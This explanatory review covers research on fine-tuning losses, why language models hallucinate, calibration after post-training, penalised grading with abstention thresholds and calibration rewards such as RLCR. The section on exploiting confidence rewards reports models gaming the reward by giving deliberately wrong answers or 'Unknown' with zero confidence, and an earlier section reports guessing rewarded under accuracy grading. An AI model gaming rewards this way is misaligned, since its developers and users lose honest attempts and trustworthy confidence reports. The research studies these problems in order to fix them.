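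Low-probability tokens account for most of the difference on mathematics. When Li and colleagues kept log-loss but ignored tokens with probability below 0.2, the Qwen model reached 38.2%, slightly more than with −p. Training a smaller Qwen model on only the most probable 10% of tokens worked better than standard fine-tuning on all of them.

Under log-loss, a few improbable tokens can dominate the gradient. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.95 to 90% of the correct tokens and 0.05 to the other 10%. If p is the correct token's probability, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p for log-loss and p(1 − p) for the loss −p. The improbable tokens therefore supply 68% of the total gradient under log-loss and 10% under −p.

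The strength of the model seems to matter more than the subject. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on the same general instructions. In pairwise comparisons of the answers, log-loss was better for the 3-billion-parameter model and −p for the 14-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, the advantage of −p grew with model size, from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

### When does emphasis on hard examples help?

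MaxRL improves accuracy by giving more weight to hard problems, while −p does so by giving less weight to hard tokens. These results are compatible. In reward training, a checker has accepted every rewarded answer, so a rare success is usually worth learning from. In fine-tuning, the target is one particular text. A capable model may assign a token low probability because the writer made a mistake or chose one of several equally good ways to continue. Training the model to copy that choice can reduce its accuracy on new problems.

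Which loss works better also depends on the probabilities a model starts with. The letters in the puzzles were unfamiliar to the models, so nearly all the information was in tokens to which they gave low probability. A loss that ignored those tokens left almost nothing to learn. Li and colleagues suggest measuring the average probability that a model gives to its training targets before choosing a loss, but they caution that this is an imperfect guide, since a model can also be confidently wrong.

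Reward training loses its advantage if the checker is unreliable. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its answers. The training method treats this as a hard problem with p = 0.01. Log-loss would give those wrong answers 100 times the weight that expected reward gives them, and MaxRL with 16 answers would give them about 14 times the weight. Rare successes should therefore get less emphasis when the checker is weak, just as they should when a classifier is trained on mislabelled data.

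The right emphasis can also change as training progresses, because a model is weak at the start and strong later. Decugis and colleagues propose FADE, which adjusts the weights during training according to the current pass rates and the entropy of the model's probabilities (how widely they are spread over the possible next tokens). On a benchmark of programming problems, FADE learned faster than the best fixed weighting they tested and reached a higher pass@k at every k.

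## Does right-or-wrong scoring teach language models to guess?

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a language model loses nothing by guessing. Developers who train or select models on such scores therefore favour models that always answer. But models make false statements even before this kind of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, to two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text by minimising log-loss, which leads it to produce hallucinations. In the second, right-or-wrong scoring gives developers little reason to remove them.

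### Why pretraining on log-loss produces falsehoods

If all the training texts are true, a model that only repeats them makes no false statements, and neither does one that always answers "I don't know". But both have a very high log-loss on new text. A model with a low log-loss has to spread its probability over everything that might plausibly come next, and some of that is false.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, generating valid text and recognising it. Let V be the number of valid texts and E the number of plausible but false ones. Half the test cases for the recognition task are real texts, and the other half are false texts drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task by accepting a text if its probability is above 1/E. The bound is

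rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (error rate in recognising valid texts) − V/E − δ,

where δ is a calibration error. It is the difference between the share of real texts with a model probability above 1/E and the share of the model's own texts above that level.

The proof treats the two kinds of recognition error separately. Each false text that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test cases, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. If a share b of real texts falls below the threshold, rejecting them adds b/2 to the recognition error. At least b − δ of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. At most V/E of that output can be valid, because there are only V valid texts, and those below the threshold have a probability of at most 1/E each. So at least b − δ − V/E of the model's output is false.

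Training on log-loss tends to make δ small. Unless δ is zero, the log-loss would fall if the probabilities of all texts above the threshold were multiplied by some common factor and all probabilities were then rescaled to sum to 1. Log-loss favours calibration for the same reason in the relabelling argument of Błasiok and colleagues.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, and real texts about it always give a date, a calibrated model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability and is wrong 99.7% of the time. Used as a recogniser, the model rejects every date, so its recognition error rate is one half and the bound is 1 − 1/364, also 99.7%. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but its δ is 1 and its log-loss is infinite.

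For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the rate of false statements from the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Alan Turing had used the same share to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of birthdays in the data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts (35 + 6 log N)/√N for N training examples and a small term that depends on the number of possible answers. With δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The theorem gives no useful minimum for national capitals, because they appear many times.

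Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinations by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are true, a model without innovation can't hallucinate. A model with innovation almost certainly hallucinates, calibrated or not, provided that true statements are rare and nothing in the data indicates which unseen statements are true. More data alone doesn't prevent this. The second condition fits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new sums.

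### Calibration before and after post-training

The calibration error δ measures how well a model matches its training text rather than whether its confidence in an answer matches its accuracy. A model can say "I don't know" far more often than its training text does and still be right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, could in principle produce such a model.

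Post-training has often made language models' confidence less reliable. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues, who counted answers with the same meaning as one answer, found the same pattern in newer open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The pretrained models were well calibrated at every size when they answered directly.

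Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on written answers, both trained on log-loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured a similar change in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was on average 9 percentage points larger after preference training than after fine-tuning.

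Right-or-wrong scoring can't be the whole explanation, because preference training doesn't use it. The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested chat models only in that format, so their results don't separate its effect from the effect of training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even pretrained models lose their calibration on mathematics and become underconfident if they reason before answering.

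All these measurements use the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 90% sure", and this stated confidence can differ from those probabilities. Log-loss pretraining rewards a model for predicting "90%" where a writer would plausibly have written it, whether or not the model is right 90% of the time.

Probabilities are hard to use to judge whether an answer is correct when a model reasons at length. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even when the answer is wrong. Taking the probabilities from the original pretrained model does not solve the problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tried this with five Qwen3 models and found it a poorer guide to correctness than how often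 repeated answers agreed.

### How grading rewards a guess

Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0, so answering is better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table gives percentages of all questions.

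| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told always to answer | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told always to answer | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |

The model o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher. Only about one in ten of its extra answers is right, but they still raise its score under right-or-wrong grading.

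The comparison shows that accuracy penalises caution, but not that training on accuracy made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. Not every wrong answer is a guess, either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models also repeat common human misconceptions, and that automatic graders sometimes reject a valid answer because it is missing from their list of accepted answers.

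Guessing is also different from sounding certain. If a grader accepts "probably 1912, but I'm not sure", right-or-wrong scoring gives a model a reason to answer but no reason to hide its doubts. The score doesn't depend on stated confidence, so training on it does nothing to keep that confidence accurate.

### Penalties with a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

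p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. Plain grading would give the same guess 0.6. Offering a credit of t for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

School exams have long used such penalties. The newer part of the proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question, and to do this in the main benchmarks, not only in special tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best across all thresholds if the question doesn't state which one applies. When the threshold is stated, a model can guess if errors carry no penalty and decline to answer if they carry a large one.

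The researchers tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple safeguard improves a model's score. With the safeguard, the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows average scores with and without the safeguard, first under plain accuracy and then with a stated penalty of 1 for errors.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Penalised score without | Penalised score with |
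|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models but raised the penalised score, so a developer who watches only accuracy would reject it. This result depends more on applying the penalty than on telling the models about it. Even when the models didn't know about the penalty, the safeguard raised GPT-5's penalised score from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling the models mainly helped those without the safeguard, and raised GPT-5's score without it from 0.05 to 0.18.

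At least one laboratory has reported a score that penalises wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering is worthwhile above a confidence of 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than plain accuracy, but not right for every use, because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong capacity limit for a lift, for example, is more harmful than a made-up acronym. They also acknowledge that tests with no stated scoring rule have an advantage, because real users rarely state one either.

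### Do models follow the threshold?

The remedy works only if models can act on the threshold they are given. The four models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, each model scored below zero, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

Moon tested smaller open models more closely, using 12 versions taken from different stages of training. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should lead models to abstain more often.

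To rule out poor confidence estimates as the explanation, Moon gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked them whether to submit it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. A gradual response to the threshold would also score below 1, but 0.04 is still very low.

Moon then had a separate program decide whether to submit the model's answer. The program asked the model whether the answer was true, corrected the resulting probability using labelled examples, and submitted the answer only if the corrected probability was above the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never leads to more answers. The program clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and used it on another, the program did worse than the instruction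 at 0.75.

Training a model to follow thresholds also had limited success. Moon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on examples with two thresholds, and its decisions didn't follow new thresholds consistently. When trained on four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still often departed from the rule in its training examples. These are small models, and the larger ones in the *Nature* study did respond to the stakes. Still, a high abstention rate on a benchmark that penalises wrong answers is weak evidence that a model bases its decision to answer on how likely it is to be right.

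### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach leaves the decision to the user and trains the model to state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, which is strictly proper, so for any given answer the best confidence to state is the true probability p of being right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

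Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of problem. The first was a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The second was a set of 15,000 mathematics problems. They compared RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, and with a second model of the same size trained with log-loss to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

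The table gives accuracy in percent and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence. The figures for "Other tasks" are averages over five or six benchmarks that the models hadn't trained on.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none (pretrained) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
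| HotpotQA | the same, with second model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | none (pretrained) | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | right-or-wrong reward | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | the same, with second model | 72.9 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the tasks used for training, and it greatly improved calibration. After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, the model's calibration error of 0.37 equaled its error rate, and its confidence was unrelated to whether its answers were right. Both results would be expected if the model reported complete certainty every time. Right-or-wrong training lowered calibration error on HotpotQA only because the model made fewer mistakes. On other tasks, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got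 worse.

The probabilities of the answer's tokens could not replace trained confidence. After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, their calibration error was 0.36, almost as high as for the stated confidence. However, they separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did.

RLCR also prompts the model to write out an analysis of its uncertainty, which might explain the improvement. To test this, Damani and colleagues asked the RLCR model to skip the analysis. Its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from RLCR's reward.

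On unfamiliar tasks, an error of 0.21 to 0.25 is still too large for anyone to take a stated confidence of 90% literally. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to responses that list several answers, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset, lists of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, the first diagnosis in the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single response from the ordinary RLCR model.

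### How a model can exploit a confidence reward

A model can always get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under RLCR this earns 0, which is less than the p² it can expect from an honest attempt. Other combinations of correctness and calibration don't guarantee that an honest attempt earns more. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt when the Brier score, twice the Brier score or log-loss is subtracted from the correctness mark.

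| Chance p of being right | Minus Brier | Minus twice Brier | Minus log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every column, so with log-loss it is the better choice whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues conclude that the added loss must be bounded. The column for twice the Brier score shows that the loss must also be small compared with the reward for being right.

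Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models exploit such rewards in practice, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed, split by difficulty, and on the easier problems of the mathematics dataset DeepMath.

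| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus log-loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the exploitable rewards, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hardest questions, where an honest attempt has the lowest expected reward. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user may prefer that to a bad guess, and these rewards in effect set an abstention threshold of 0.5 or 0.65. But the developer didn't choose the threshold, and the reward is the same for "Unknown" as for a false answer. On DeepMath the model stopped giving any correct answers, even on problems it could otherwise solve about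 half the time.

Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards resist exploitation. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence is best if the reward is proper, which requires

q·f′(q) + (1 − q)·g′(q) = 0,

with f never falling and g never rising as q increases. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), and its slope in p simplifies to f(p) − g(p). A better chance of being right never lowers the reward if f is at least as large as g everywhere. Since f − g is smallest at low confidence, it is enough to check there: a right answer must pay at least as much as a wrong one even when both come with a confidence close to zero.

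Log-loss fails this test because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. An unlimited penalty for confident wrong answers does not distort the incentives. For example, scoring right answers by f(q) = q and wrong answers by g(q) = q + log(1 − q) passes the test, although g falls without limit as q approaches 1.

These rewards are closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Imagine a quiz with threshold t, which a model answers if its stated confidence is above t, winning 1 point or losing t/(1 − t). Averaging over many such quizzes, with weight w(t) on each threshold, gives

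f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that resists exploitation has this form, apart from constants added to f and g. Weights of 2(1 − t) give the RLCR reward, and equal weights give the reward with the unlimited penalty. The form is the same as Schervish's mixture of decisions, except that the decision is whether to answer instead of whether to treat.

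The theorem describes the best possible behaviour under a reward, which training may not reach. The reward with equal weights can't be exploited, yet it cut accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems to 33%. Conversely, Tan and colleagues found no sign of exploitation when they multiplied the log-loss term by about 0.19. That reward favours a deliberate error only when the chance of being right is very small, and limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 removes that incentive.
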